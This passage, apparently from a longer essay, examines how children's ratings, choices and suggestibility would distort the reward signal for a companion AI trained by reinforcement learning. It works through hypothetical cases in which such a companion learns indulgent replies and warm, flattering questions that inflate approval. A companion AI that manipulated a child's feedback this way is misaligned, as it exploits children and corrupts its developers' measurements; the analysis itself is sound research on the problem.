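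TAMER, the method behind the French robot, avoids the cycle more simply by using only the immediate feedback on each action, which amounts to setting γ to 0. Knox and colleagues justify this by arguing that a human trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when judging it. This is plausible for an adult watching Tetris, but much less so for a six-year-old who cheers when a toy offers another story at midnight. Ho and colleagues also point out that a learner with γ set to 0 can't use feedback on one step to work out the value of the steps that lead to it.

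A signal-reading companion could also correct for a child's generosity if its designer knew how often she praised good and bad answers. Suppose she praises 90% of good answers and 60% of bad ones, and complains about the rest. If the companion initially gives an answer a 50% chance of being good, praise raises that only to 60%, while a complaint lowers it to 20%.

Even a companion that interprets a child's feedback perfectly learns only what the child wants. If she would rather hear "Brilliant!" than a correction when she gets a sum wrong, the companion will infer that it should say "Brilliant!" It would have no incentive to upset her so that it could comfort her, but it could still become indulgent.

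## Smiley-face ratings and what children's scores measure

A designer can ask a child for a score instead of guessing what her praise means. Researchers who test technology with children often use the Smileyometer, a row of five faces labeled "Awful", "Not very good", "Good", "Really good" and "Brilliant". Read, MacFarlane and Casey introduced it in 2002, with faces drawn by children. Children took a straight mouth to mean boredom or irritation, so the middle face smiles slightly, which makes three of the five faces happy. Researchers usually number the faces from 1 to 5, and a learning system could use those numbers as its reward.

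Read and Horton (2025), in *Using the Smileyometer to Measure UX with Children*, reviewed 87 papers that used some version of the smiley-face scale to rate products such as games, museum exhibits, storybooks and robots. Critics complain that young children give almost everything the top score, which would make the scores useless for telling a good product from a better one. Read helped invent the scale, and both researchers think this complaint is partly unfounded.

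### How often children give everything the same score

In the first studies of the Smileyometer, about 60% of the 116 children, aged six to ten, chose the top score both before and after an activity. In 2006, Read and MacFarlane had 47 children aged seven to nine and 26 aged twelve to thirteen rate a set of online games. More than 40% of the younger children gave every game the same score, compared with fewer than 10% of the older ones. The younger group also gave higher scores, averaging 3.86 compared with 3.49 for the older group.

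A child who gives every game a 5 may well have enjoyed them all, but her scores can't help a system choose between them. In an equal mix of the two age groups, more than 60% of the children whose scores varied would be twelve or thirteen. A shared companion trained on the differences in those children's scores would lean towards older children's preferences, even if its maker sold it to both groups.

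The problem also appears in larger studies. *Measuring Children's User Experience with E-Assessments* (Lehnert, 2024) reports extreme answers and skipped questions among 3,263 children aged six to eight, who answered with smileys, thumbs or nodding heads. Interviews with another 25 children suggested unclear questions, the labels, the number of options and satisficing (settling for the first answer that will do) as possible causes.

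An earlier experiment makes the number of options a less likely cause. Chambers and Johnston (2002), in *Developmental Differences in Children's Use of Rating Scales*, tested 60 children aged five to twelve. The younger children gave extreme answers about feelings but not about physical quantities, whether they had three choices or five. They could evidently use the middle of a scale, but they found it hard, or saw no reason, to place a feeling there. "How much did you like talking to me?" is also a question about a feeling, so younger children may give extreme answers to it too.

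*Children's Scales of Pleasure and Arousal* seems to contradict this, because children as young as three used its pleasure scale reliably and accurately, but they were judging the pleasure conveyed by drawings, photographs and emotion words. A child may be able to see that a face is only slightly happy long before she can say that she is only slightly happy herself.

### When the scores do separate good from better

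The best evidence for the Smileyometer comes from a 2012 study in which Read asked adult experts to predict how children would score three products. The experts predicted that six- and seven-year-olds would give one product a high score and the other two medium scores after using them. The 24 children's average scores were 4.8, 3.5 and 3.6. The experts predicted the same pattern for 48 children aged thirteen to fourteen, whose averages were 4.6, 4.0 and 3.4.

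The experts were less accurate at predicting what the younger children would expect before using a product. A product that was supposed to look exciting got 3.7, while one that was supposed to look middling got 4.4. Still, the scores after use show that an average can rank products correctly even when many children score generously. The experts were predicting enjoyment, though, so their success doesn't show that children give higher scores to what is good for them.

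Read and Horton also report a new study of 135 children aged eight to eleven, who each rated three of four tabletop games. Only four children chose "Brilliant" every time. As the researchers had expected, a game with a biting plastic shark scored highest, averaging 4.30. The other three averaged between 3.54 and 3.65.

Their results for three- and four-year-olds are harder to interpret. These children rated learning activities over four weeks, and the share who chose "Brilliant" both before and after an activity rose from 14% in the first week to 40% in the fourth. Read and Horton take the variety of scores as a sign that the children were discriminating. But children who pointed at random would also give varied scores, and would choose "Brilliant" twice only 4% of the time. One researcher saw a child pick "not very good" while evidently having a great time. Another suspected that some children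 had understood only the instruction to point to a face. In *Animated Scale*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2024) conclude from earlier research that the Smileyometer is reliable mainly between the ages of ten and twelve.

Read and Horton also argue that scores are high partly because researchers try to give children enjoyable experiences. If so, the children aren't necessarily being too generous, but their scores still wouldn't help a learning system choose between replies. Most replies from a decent companion would be enjoyable too, so they would all score close to 5.

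### A scale with no unhappy faces

In *Five Degrees of Happiness*, Hall, Hume and Tazzyman (2016) tried to solve the problem by changing the faces. They were comparing two versions of MIXER, a game in which children aged nine to eleven advise a virtual boy called Tom. Players built messages from icons in one version and chose sentences from a menu in the other. In a pilot, 12 children tended to give a very high score to whichever version they tried first, which left no room to rate the second one higher.

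The researchers redrew the faces in a more colourful and dramatic style and tested 71 more children. The scores for the two versions still differed little, although the children clearly preferred the icons. When they could put a gold star on their favourite, 55 chose the icons and five chose the menu. The paper doesn't account for the other 11.

Hall and colleagues then made the lowest face progressively happier. When it was slightly unhappy, none of 23 children used it, even for homework. When it was neutral, four of 26 children used it, but only for homework. When all five faces were happy, a group of 29 children used the whole scale, including for the game itself. This is probably because children avoid negative faces, which leaves only two or three usable points on a scale that contains them.

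A wider spread of answers is useful only if it reflects real differences in what children think. Hall and colleagues did not ask children to compare the icon and menu versions on the new scale, so it's unclear whether the scale would have shown the preference that the stars did. In the final evaluation, with 132 children, the median score for liking MIXER was 5, so at least half still gave the top score. Read and Horton see the same skew in these results as in their own scale. The new scale also has no face for a child to choose when a companion has frightened her.

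Other designs change the question or animate the faces. The International Association for the Study of Pain describes asking preschoolers first whether something hurts, then whether the hurt is small, medium or large. This seems to improve the scores of four-year-olds but not three-year-olds. A companion could ask about a story in the same way, but young children tend to say yes, which would make the first answer less reliable. Li and colleagues gave 62 children aged seven to fourteen a four-point scale of animated faces that nodded or shook their heads. The answers were reasonably consistent overall, but an item with reversed wording fitted poorly with the others.

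### Order, mood and who asks

A score also depends on when the child gives it. In Read and Horton's study of tabletop games, children who played Top Trumps first gave it 3.95 on average, while those who played it third gave it 3.33. Dobble, a matching game, fell from 3.71 to 3.21. These drops are nearly as large as the shark game's lead over its closest rival. The shark game and bingo scored slightly higher in third place, so boredom can't fully explain the changes. With only about 30 children in each position, some of the differences may be due to chance.

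The researchers had suspected that a very good game would make the next one look worse, but found little sign of it. Dobble scored 3.5 among children who played it straight after the shark game and 3.75 among those who played it just before. Expectations differed more between the groups. Children who started with the shark game predicted a score of 3.5 for it, while those who had just played Dobble predicted 4.5, perhaps because they had watched classmates enjoying the shark game. Using raw scores as a companion AI's reward would credit all such changes to its latest reply.

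Some of the score reflects the mood a child arrives in. Hall and colleagues asked the 71 children how they felt before they played anything. On a scale from 1 ("wow!") to 5 ("oh dear!"), their average answer was 1.67. The children were about to do something more exciting than an ordinary lesson, and their good mood may have improved the scores of both versions.

Children's ratings can also depend on who asks for them. Van der Sluis, van Dijk and Perloy (2012), in *Measuring Fun and Enjoyment of Children in a Museum*, describe such experimenter effects as a known weakness of asking people how much they enjoyed something. According to Read and Horton, a 2020 study by Lehnert and colleagues found that women's voices seemed to limit extremely positive ratings. Hall and colleagues suggest that children don't like telling an adult that the system she built isn't very good. A child who didn't like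 a talking companion would have to tell the companion itself. If the companion could adjust its tone of voice, it might learn to exploit that reluctance when it asked for a rating.

### Two replies that both get a 5

Suppose a six-year-old tells her companion AI that a friend didn't invite her to a party. Reply A is "Maybe she forgot. You could ask her tomorrow." Reply B is "She's mean. I would always invite you." A is better for the child because it might repair the friendship.

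Suppose 100 six-year-olds score both replies. Twenty of them use the whole scale, giving A an average of 4.0 and B an average of 3.5. The other 80 give both replies a 5. The table compares this group with one in which all 100 children score like the first twenty.

| | All 100 use the whole scale | 80 of the 100 give both replies a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of A | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Average score of B | 3.5 | 4.7 |
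| A's lead | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ratings of each reply needed for a clear result | 32 | 368 |
| Children who must take a point off A to erase its lead | 50 | 10 |

A "clear result" here means a lead twice as large as its standard error. The calculation assumes that different children rate each reply and that scores from children who use the whole scale have a standard deviation of 1. The generous children shrink A's lead to a fifth of its size, so a developer needs more than eleven times as many ratings to get a clear result.

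The last row shows a more worrying problem, because extra data can't fix it. Suppose some of the 80 generous children take one point off A because they had hoped to hear that the friend was mean. If ten do so, A's lead disappears. If twenty do, A's average falls to 4.6 and B leads by 0.1, although 60 of the 100 children still give both replies a 5. This small preference for the pleasing reply decides the outcome because the scores otherwise differ so little. If the developer trains a language model on these averages with a loose penalty of λ = 0.1, the final stage multiplies the odds of B against A by e^(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7.

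### Asking children to choose

The gold stars in the MIXER study suggest an alternative method, asking a child which of two things she prefers. Zaman (2011), in *Making choices and mixing methods. Extending the Fun Toolkit*, describes a version for preschoolers called "This or That". The child tries several products, an adult asks which one she likes better, and she answers by pointing. Zaman argues that this makes fewer cognitive and social demands on her than other methods. In a 2013 comparison by Zaman and colleagues, This or That worked better than the Smileyometer with preschoolers. Read and Horton object that the two games in that comparison were very similar and that the children hadn't given the ratings before play that the Smileyometer's designers recommend.

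Baxter, Horton and colleagues used both methods in *Pots and Pans, Books and Stories, Apps and Tablets*, with eight children aged three and four. Over three weeks, the children repeatedly scored a learning app, a story read by a teacher, and free play in the home corner, an area for pretend play. In the first week the app averaged 4.8 and the story 4.6, but all seven children who made a choice preferred the app. Over the three weeks, children chose the app over the story 22 times to 0, and over the home corner 18 times to 4. The pairwise formula used in RLHF would turn the 18–4 result into a score gap of 1.5.

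Those choices were clear, but they may have had little to do with the app's quality. In the third week the app failed to load on some tablets and the children had to share, yet all seven preferred it to the story. Baxter and colleagues attribute such results partly to the "mesmerizing" effect of tablets and advise researchers to allow for it.

Food studies give mixed evidence on whether asking children to choose works better than asking them to score. *Do children really eat what they like?* distinguishes liking, which children usually express as a score, from preference, which they express by ranking. It cites a 1979 study by Birch in which preschoolers' rankings of sandwich fillings strongly predicted how much of each they ate. In *Measuring food liking in children* (Leon, Couronne and colleagues, 1999), 169 children aged four to ten judged five jam biscuits by scoring, paired choice and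 ranking, then repeated each method. Scoring separated the biscuits slightly better and gave slightly more repeatable results, but when the children picked a packet to keep, their decision agreed more closely with their paired choices and rankings than with their scores. None of the methods gave repeatable results at ages four and five.

Paired choice helps RLHF because a child who would give both replies a 5 has to choose between them. This removes the ceiling, but the more sensitive measure also picks up her liking for the pleasing reply, so it would make the companion indulgent faster. Suppose that in the party example, 70% of the 80 generous children choose B and the other 20 children all choose A. B wins by 56 to 44, a score gap of 0.24, and with λ at 0.1 the odds of B rise about elevenfold.

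Comparing replies may also be harder than comparing toys. The preschoolers could point to things they had just used, but a child who can't read would have to listen to two replies and remember the first. Leon and colleagues found that colour influenced children more when they saw the biscuits together. A silly voice or a joke might similarly influence children more when they compare two spoken replies.

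Paired choice also can't show that both replies were bad. Read and Horton cite a study of robots in which some children did choose "Awful", and a developer who collected only comparisons would miss that warning.

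## Experiments on how easily children's answers are swayed

Smiley faces and paired choices are useful feedback only if a child's answer depends on what she thinks of the companion's reply, but it may also depend on how the companion asks. Suggestibility is the tendency to change an answer or belief because of how someone asks a question or what others say. Many of the classic experiments on it used adult questioners, because the researchers wanted to know how far courts could trust child witnesses, but a few used robots.

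### Three robots that misjudged a line

In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) gave 43 British children aged seven to nine what the experimenter called an "eye test". A screen showed one line beside three others, and the child had to say which of the three was the same length as the first. The psychologist Solomon Asch introduced this task in 1951 to see whether people would go along with a group that was plainly wrong.

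Twenty-one of the children did the test alone. The other 22 sat at a table with three humanoid robots, each 58 centimetres tall, and answered after them. On 12 of the 18 trials, all three robots gave the same wrong answer.

On those 12 trials, the children with robots were significantly less accurate than the children tested alone, and 74% of their mistakes matched the robots' answer. Each trial had two wrong lines, so random mistakes would have matched about half the time. When the robots were right, their presence didn't reduce accuracy, so they weren't simply distracting the children. Sixty adults also took the test, either alone, with robots, or with three people who were in on the experiment. The adults conformed to the people but not to the robots.

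This is the clearest evidence that a machine can change what a child says, but three robots that all agree are not much like a single companion. Asch found that conformity fell drastically when even one member of the group disagreed with the rest. Vollmer and colleagues also note that the children may have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots in. The experiment had no comparison group of children sitting with other children, so we can't tell whether robots sway a child more or less than her classmates do.

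The children also had to answer aloud. In Asch's experiments, people who wrote their answers privately tended to resist the group. The children with robots may have seen which line matched, but nobody asked them again in private.

### Saying yes

Young children can give misleading approval even without group pressure, because they often say yes whatever the question. In *Do young children always say yes to yes-no questions?*, Fritzley and Lee (2003) found a consistent yes-bias in two-year-olds, mixed results in three-year-olds, and no bias in four- and five-year-olds when they could understand the question.

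Fritzley's thesis, which has the same title, gives figures for 20 children at each age. The researchers showed the children objects such as a red ball and asked whether it was round, whether it was black, and whether it was for "counbing", a made-up word. Two-year-olds said yes to 72% of the nonsense questions about familiar objects, and five-year-olds to 14%. The children could say "I don't know", but did so in only 3% of their answers, and no two- or three-year-old said it in answer to a nonsense question.

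The thesis's data can also be used to calculate how likely a child's yes is to be correct. With unfamiliar objects, two-year-olds said yes about 94% of the time when that was correct and 71% when it was wrong. If both answers are equally likely to begin with, a two-year-old's yes raises the chance that yes is correct from 50% to only 57%. For five-year-olds the rates were 91% and 10%, so their yes raises it to 90%. *Young children's response tendencies toward yes–no questions concerning actions* (2019) notes that other studies disagree about the details, with some finding a yes-bias, some finding none, and some finding a bias towards no.

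A companion for four-year-olds may also face this problem, because older preschoolers can say yes for a different reason. *Three- and 4-year-old children's response tendencies to various interviewers* (Okanda, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which a live adult, an adult on video or a robot on video questioned 115 Japanese children about objects such as an apple and a shoe horn. Three-year-olds showed a yes-bias towards almost every interviewer, including the robot, while four-year-olds showed one only towards the live adult. The paper concludes that three-year-olds say yes automatically, but four-year-olds do so under social pressure, which a robot on a screen apparently doesn't exert.

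*Children's yes bias and preferences toward others* (Okanda, 2023) reports experiments in which a robot called Nao asked children whether it was cute, cool, clever or strong, and whether it was ugly, creepy, clumsy or a crybaby. Human questioners asked the same things about themselves. The children answered the robot and the humans in the same way. Children of every age tested showed a yes-bias on the flattering questions. On the unflattering ones, three-year-olds showed no bias, while older children leaned towards no. Okanda suggests that the older children were being considerate.

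This is the closest experiment to a companion asking a child for a rating. However, it can't distinguish answers given out of kindness from sincere ones, because a child who says Nao is cute may well mean it, and there is no right answer to check against, as there is for questions about apples. A developer who reads children's answers as feedback has the same difficulty.

### Sam Stone and the dirty teddy bear

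Research on child witnesses avoids this difficulty because the researchers know what happened. In *The Effects of Stereotypes and Suggestions on Preschoolers' Reports* (Leichtman and Ceci, 1995), a man called Sam Stone visited the day-care classes of 176 children aged three to six. He said hello, remarked that he knew the story the children were hearing, walked round the room and left after about two minutes.

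In the month before Sam's visit, one group of children heard 12 stories about how kind and clumsy he was. A second group had four weekly interviews after the visit that falsely suggested he had ripped a book and dirtied a teddy bear. One question was whether he had dirtied the bear on purpose or by accident. A third group had both the stories and the suggestions, and a control group had neither. About ten weeks after the visit, a new interviewer asked every child what had happened, then asked specifically about the book and the bear. If a child claimed to have seen Sam do the damage, the interviewer gently challenged the child by asking, "You didn't really see him do this, did you?"

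| Three- and four-year-olds | Made a false claim unprompted | Said it happened when asked | Said they had seen it | Kept to it when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stories nor suggestions | 0% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Stories only | 0% | 37% | 18% | 10% |
| Suggestions only | 21% | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| Both | 46% | 72% | 44% | 21% |

The first column of figures counts children, and the others count answers. Five- and six-year-olds did better, but 30% of those who had both the stories and the suggestions still made a false claim unprompted. Leichtman and Ceci assigned whole classes, only eight in all, to the four conditions. Differences between classes may therefore explain part of the gaps, though the rise from 10% to 72% is very large.

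The 47 children in the control group said nothing false when the interviewer simply asked them to describe the visit. In their review *Suggestibility of the child witness*, Ceci and Bruck (1993) note that researchers on both sides of the argument about child witnesses agree that children can be highly accurate if adults don't try to bias them. Much of the error comes from the questioning, which a companion AI might control itself.

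A companion could ask such questions without lying. "What was your favourite part?" assumes that the child liked the story, just as the question about the bear assumed that Sam had dirtied it. A companion that often says "We always have so much fun!" would be telling the child something like the stories about clumsy Sam.

Watching a child give praise might not help an observer judge whether it is accurate. Leichtman and Ceci showed videos of three children to 119 researchers and clinicians who specialised in children's testimony. The viewers rated the least accurate child as the most credible and the completely accurate one as the least credible. Leichtman and Ceci had picked the three videos for their variety, so this was more of a demonstration than a survey, but later audiences did no better.

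### Asking the same question twice

Repeating a question can change a child's answer, even when the wording is neutral. In *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2020), four- and five-year-olds guessed which of two cups hid a sticker. The experimenter then said "Is that your final guess?" and asked again. Fourteen of 22 children switched when the experimenter had looked under the cups, compared with 7 of 22 when she had not.

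In a second experiment, the figures were 12 of 18 and 6 of 18. Each experiment's result is significant only on a one-sided test, but the combined difference, 26 of 40 against 13 of 40, would rarely arise by chance.

Bonawitz and colleagues argue that switching is sensible. In recordings of mothers talking to young children, the mothers followed 92% of correct answers with a positive response and only 8% with a neutral query such as repeating the question. They followed 35% of wrong answers with a neutral query. If a child's answer is as likely to be right as wrong, and her mother follows it up with a neutral query, the chance that it was wrong is

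0.35 / (0.35 + 0.08) ≈ 81%

If this explanation is right, children should change their answers most when the questioner knows the truth. A companion that repeats a quiz question could therefore lead a child to abandon a correct answer. If it asks again whether she liked a story, she should be less inclined to infer that her first answer was wrong, because she is the one who knows. She might still conclude that "no" was an unwelcome answer.

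### Giving way and changing one's mind

A child who gives a false answer may be going along with the interviewer without believing it, or may have come to believe it. The two are hard to separate in the table's results. Among the three- and four-year-olds who had both the stories and the suggestions, false answers fell from 72% to 44% when the interviewer asked what they had seen for themselves, and to 21% after the challenge. The 21% looks like the best estimate of changed memories, but the challenge was itself a leading question. Some children may have dropped a false memory to be agreeable, while others may have kept to a story they didn't believe to avoid contradicting themselves.

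Both can happen to the same child. Leichtman and Ceci describe a Texas murder case in which a child's testimony had helped put a man on death row. Years later, 12 days before he was due to be executed, she withdrew it. She said that repeated questioning had confused her, and also that "I wanted to help the adults." Her new statement led to a stay, and he eventually went free.

If a bored child says she liked the story, a companion that learns from feedback records +1 whether she is being polite or has come to believe it. But a child who is only being polite is still bored and may tell her mother so afterwards, while one who has changed her mind keeps the new opinion and may go on to want things she would not otherwise have wanted.

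A developer could check whether a child is praising a toy's story out of politeness by having someone other than the toy ask for her opinion. Vollmer and colleagues cite an experiment by Nass, Moon and Carney in which people evaluated a computer more favourably when that computer asked for the evaluation than when they answered on a different one. If a child's approval of the story falls when her mother asks instead of the toy, part of it was probably politeness towards the toy. If it stays high, she may have liked the story, or the toy may have persuaded her that she did. To tell which, the developer would need a comparison group that heard the same story without the persuasion.

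### How a companion could learn to ask warmly

Imagine a companion that can end a story by asking "Was that good or not so good?" in a flat voice, or "Did you like that? I made it just for you!" in a warm one. Suppose a share p of children like the story and say so. Of the rest, a share s approve of it anyway. Then

approval rate = p + (1 − p)s

Suppose s is 0 for the neutral question and 0.5 for the warm one.

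| | Approval after the neutral question | Approval after the warm question |
|---|---|---|
| Story that 60% of children like | 60% | 80% |
| Story that 80% of children like | 80% | 90% |

The companion starts by asking both questions equally often. If approval counts as +1 and disapproval as −1, the weaker story averages 0.2 with the neutral question and 0.6 with the warm one. The update rule attributes the difference to the question, since nothing else has changed. A toy that picks the action with the highest value will soon ask the warm question every time. If a reward model learns the same two averages, training a language model with a loose penalty of λ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the warm question by e^(0.4/0.1), or about 55.

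Telling the better story instead of the weaker one raises approval by 20 percentage points with the neutral question, but by only 10 with the warm question. In general, the warm question multiplies the benefit of a better story by 1 − s, so the more effectively a companion asks for approval, the less approval it gains by telling a better story.

These figures are invented, and the effect may be smaller in practice. In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues had an adult introduce a fluffy robot to children aged three to seven as either a new friend or a machine. The introduction changed where the children looked, but not what they said about the robot. This is weak evidence against the mechanism because only 22 children took part, and 90% wanted to play with the robot again, so a friendlier introduction could not have raised that figure much.

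Asking children to choose between two replies doesn't prevent the problem, because the companion could learn which order works best. According to UC Irvine's *If asked the right way toddlers will choose broccoli over cake* (2019), children under three who hear "cake or broccoli?" say broccoli about eight times out of ten, because it comes last. *Cake or broccoli?*, the research article on the experiment, notes that adults tend to choose the first option. A developer who tested the question on adults could therefore correct for order in the wrong direction.

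Randomising the order would cancel this bias, and a fixed recording would stop the companion from adjusting its question. But a language model could still learn to say something endearing just before the question, and models trained on simulated users have learned worse tactics.

### Whom children believe

Children trust some sources more than others. In *Living in a digital ecology*, 180 Chinese preschoolers, averaging about four years old, learned new words from a voice assistant, a robot or a person. They trusted the machines that had been accurate and distrusted the inaccurate ones, but they generally trusted people even after mistakes. In *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026) found that three-year-olds hesitated to side with an accurate robot against an inaccurate human, while five-year-olds put accuracy first.

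Children may become even more sceptical when they reach school age. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults played a word-guessing game with a human or robot partner that was right at first and then repeatedly wrong. The older children trusted their partner less than the younger children or the adults did, and became more sceptical after the errors.

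That seems to conflict with Vollmer's experiment, in which adults resisted the robots and children as old as nine did not. But the word game measured whether people relied on a partner's information, while the line test measured whether they would contradict a group aloud. In the line test, the robots were wrong two-thirds of the time about something the children could see. A child can distrust a toy's facts and still not want to hurt its feelings, so her selective trust protects her beliefs from the toy's influence more than it protects her ratings.

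It protects her beliefs only if she can spot the mistakes. Preschoolers can tell when a robot misnames a ball, but not when a chatbot gives the wrong cause for an earthquake. When they can't tell, they may judge by how confident the speaker sounds. The University of Montana's *UM Research Studies How Children Decide Who and What to Trust* (2026) describes research in which younger children preferred to learn from confident people, even those who had been wrong before or lacked knowledge. Children became more discerning by about age eight.

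*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that some older children called a chatbot they had built trustworthy because it reliably did what they had designed it to do, even when they had designed it to give wrong answers. Middle-school pupils trusted their chatbots more than the quality of the designs justified, while high-school pupils' trust followed quality more closely. The researchers treat this age difference as exploratory.

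In a literature review posted on the open repository Zenodo, Sophia argues that RLHF makes this worse because training on human approval makes language models fluent and overconfident, which removes the cues children use to judge a source. Sophia calls this a structural consequence of RLHF and cites proofs that such training amplifies sycophancy. This overstates the case, because the proof by Shapira and colleagues applies only where raters favour agreement on average.

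The narrower claim, that fluent answers get past children's checks, is plausible but rests on separate findings about language models and about children. A direct test would have a chatbot give the same wrong answers fluently to some children and hesitantly to others, then compare how many each group believed.

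## Experiments on whether children's preferences hold steady

A child's answer may change even when nobody has tried to sway it. A girl who picks the dinosaur story today may pick the space story next week. Calling her preferences unstable could mean that she contradicts herself within minutes, that she answers differently when someone asks again, that she grabs what is nearest and regrets it later, or that she has grown up a little and likes different things. A companion AI that learns from her would need a different remedy in each case.

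### Contradictory choices between snacks

In *GARP for Kids* (2001), Harbaugh, Krause and Berry tested whether children contradict themselves in a single sitting. They gave 11 pages of choices to 31 second-graders (about seven years old), 42 sixth-graders (about eleven) and 55 undergraduates. Each page listed three to seven bundles of potato chips and juice boxes, and participants circled the one they liked best. The researchers then picked one page and gave participants the bundle they had circled on it, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

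The test of consistency is a rule from economics, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which assumes that more of either snack is always better. Suppose a child circles 3 juices and 2 bags of chips on a page that also offers 2 juices and 4 bags. She must prefer her choice to 2 juices and 3 bags, because that is the rejected bundle with one bag fewer. On another page, she circles 2 juices and 3 bags over 4 juices and 2 bags. By the same reasoning, she must prefer 2 juices and 3 bags to 3 juices and 2 bags. She can't prefer each bundle to the other, so both choices count as violations.

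| Group | Average violations in 11 choices | Share with no violations | Average budget wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| About age 7 | 4.3 | 26% | 7% |
| About age 11 | 2.1 | 62% | 4% |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 65% | 6% |
| Simulated random choices | 8.3 | 2% | 25% |

The last column shows the estimated share of a page's notional budget that a participant wasted by choosing inconsistently. Seven-year-olds broke the rule twice as often as eleven-year-olds, but their violations wasted little of the budget, which suggests that they mostly contradicted themselves over bundles they liked about equally. A second look also helped them. They changed two answers on average when the researchers went through the pages again, and those who changed more ended up with fewer violations than their first answers predicted. A companion could likewise let a child revise a rating.

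A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can't reproduce contradictory preferences. If a child prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, once each, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal, and the model learns nothing from the three choices. Such contradictions act as random error as long as they don't consistently favour one option. Harbaugh and colleagues counted violations but didn't report whether the inconsistent choices favoured chips or juice, so their results don't show whether this condition holds.

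### The same question a week later

In *Validation of an iPad activity* (2017), Wiseman, Harris and Downes showed pairs of photographs, such as apples and cake, or swimming and a computer, to 86 Australian children aged three to five. The children pointed to the food or activity they liked best, and scored a point for each healthy or active choice. They repeated the test seven days later. The correlation between the two scores was 0.61 for food and only 0.30 for activities. If the spread of scores stays the same, a child who scores 2 points above average one week should score about 1.2 points above average the next week for food, and about 0.6 for activities.

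These correlations describe total scores, which can hide changes in single answers. A child who picks apples over cake but cookies over oranges, and then reverses both choices, gets the same total. Wiseman and colleagues came closer to single answers by offering the children the real foods and games. The real choice matched the earlier one 73% of the time for food and 63% for activities, where guessing would give 50%. If a child has a firm favourite in a share k of the pairs and picks at random in the rest, then

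agreement = k + (1 − k)/2

This gives a k of 46% for food and 26% for activities. Some of the mismatches may come from the difference between a photograph and a real snack, so the true values of k could be higher. But when a companion asks a four-year-old which game she wants, her answer is probably fairly arbitrary much of the time.

Repeating the question works well if the differences between weeks are random. By the standard formula for combining tests, the average of four sessions of activity choices would be about as reliable as one session of food choices. But if the child's taste is changing, the average mixes her old preferences with her new ones.

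### One story tonight or two tomorrow

In the marshmallow test, a researcher leaves a preschooler alone with a treat and promises her a bigger one if she can wait. A child who says she wants the bigger treat, waits four minutes and then eats the small one has reversed her own decision. Psychologists often describe such reversals with a hyperbolic formula, in which a reward of size A after a delay D has a present value of

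A/(1 + kD)

Here k measures impatience. Suppose a child with a k of 2 per day can have one story tonight or two tomorrow. Tonight's story is worth 1 to her and tomorrow's two are worth 2/3, so she takes the one. A week earlier, the same options would have been worth 1/15 and 2/17, so she would have chosen to wait. A companion that asks her at bedtime therefore gets the opposite answer from one that asks a week earlier.

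Patience increases with age, but the marshmallow test tracks it poorly past the early school years. *Neuropsychological Development of Cool and Hot Executive Functions*, a review of research on ages six to twelve, found two studies with marshmallow-style tasks, and in both, scores reached a ceiling at age seven. The only study in the review that measured discounting, meaning how much a reward loses value with delay, found improvement between six and twelve.

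A child who won't wait for a second marshmallow may also have a good reason, since it may never come. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, children waited an average of 734 seconds out of a possible 900, but the averages were 535 and 394 seconds in two groups that had first dealt with an adult who failed to keep commitments. Similarly, if a toy says "more tomorrow" and then loses its connection, a child could look impatient when she has learned not to rely on it.

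Waiting time isn't a steady trait either. *Evaluating a Board Game Designed to Promote Young Children's Delay of Gratification* includes a control group that took the test twice without the training. The group's average wait fell by only 18 seconds, but individual changes ranged from a decrease of 476 seconds to an increase of 572. A companion that classified a child as patient or impatient after one evening would often be wrong.

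The test is famous for claims that it predicts how children fare later in life. *Predicting mid-life capital formation with pre-school delay of gratification* reports that follow-ups of children from Stanford's nursery school, beginning in the 1980s, linked longer waits to better self-regulation in adolescence. Later work weakened these claims. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A New Approach to the Marshmallow Test Yields Complicated Findings*, a 2018 replication by Watts, Duncan and Quan found no sign that waiting predicted later behaviour or personality. Another team, which included the test's inventor, Walter Mischel, followed the Stanford children into their forties. UCLA Anderson Review's *New Study Disavows Marshmallow Test's Predictive Powers* reports that waiting time did not predict about a dozen outcomes, including net worth and smoking.

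So a developer has little basis for claiming that a toy that teaches waiting will improve a child's adult life. The feedback is still biased, because it depends only on what the child wants when she answers. If she rates a midnight story +1 at night but would rate it −1 at breakfast, a toy that asks only at night learns a value of +1, while a toy that asks both times learns 0. Asking in the morning helps if the child connects her tiredness with the story.

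### Boredom and growing up

Preferences can also change permanently, or at least for long enough to matter. Liem and Zandstra (2009), in *Children's liking and wanting of snack products*, followed 242 children aged seven to twelve in Istanbul for three weeks. Most ate a study snack every day, while a control group ate no daily snacks. Before and after, the children rated how much they liked the snacks and how much they wanted to eat them right then. Wanting fell for every snack eaten daily. Liking mostly held steady for small snacks but fell for a large chocolate-hazelnut bar. The control group's ratings didn't change.

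Several features of the study make these results less certain. The researchers gave most children a snack the child had ranked first or second, so some high early scores would have fallen anyway. Another 99 children started but didn't finish, some because they no longer wanted to take part, and bored children may have been more likely to leave. The paper treats liking for the small chocolate-hazelnut snack as stable, but the printed test statistic would normally count as a significant fall. Zandstra worked for Unilever, which made the snacks.

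The wording of a companion's question matters because children can like something without wanting it. A child might keep answering "Did you like the story?" with a 5 after they have stopped wanting to hear it. When children could choose among three snacks each day, they ended up choosing the ones they liked at the end of the study, and how much they had liked each snack at the start added little to predicting their choices.

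Growing up is slower, and researchers usually study it by comparing children of different ages. According to *Waiting for the better reward*, the ability to delay gratification changes dramatically in the preschool years and matures into early adolescence. Tastes may not keep pace with other kinds of development. Among the Australian preschoolers, knowledge of healthy foods rose from 3.3 out of 10 at age three to 6.4 at age five, but the number of healthy foods they preferred was 3.5 at three, 4.4 at four and 3.6 at five. These averages can't show how many children changed their minds, because each age group contains different children.

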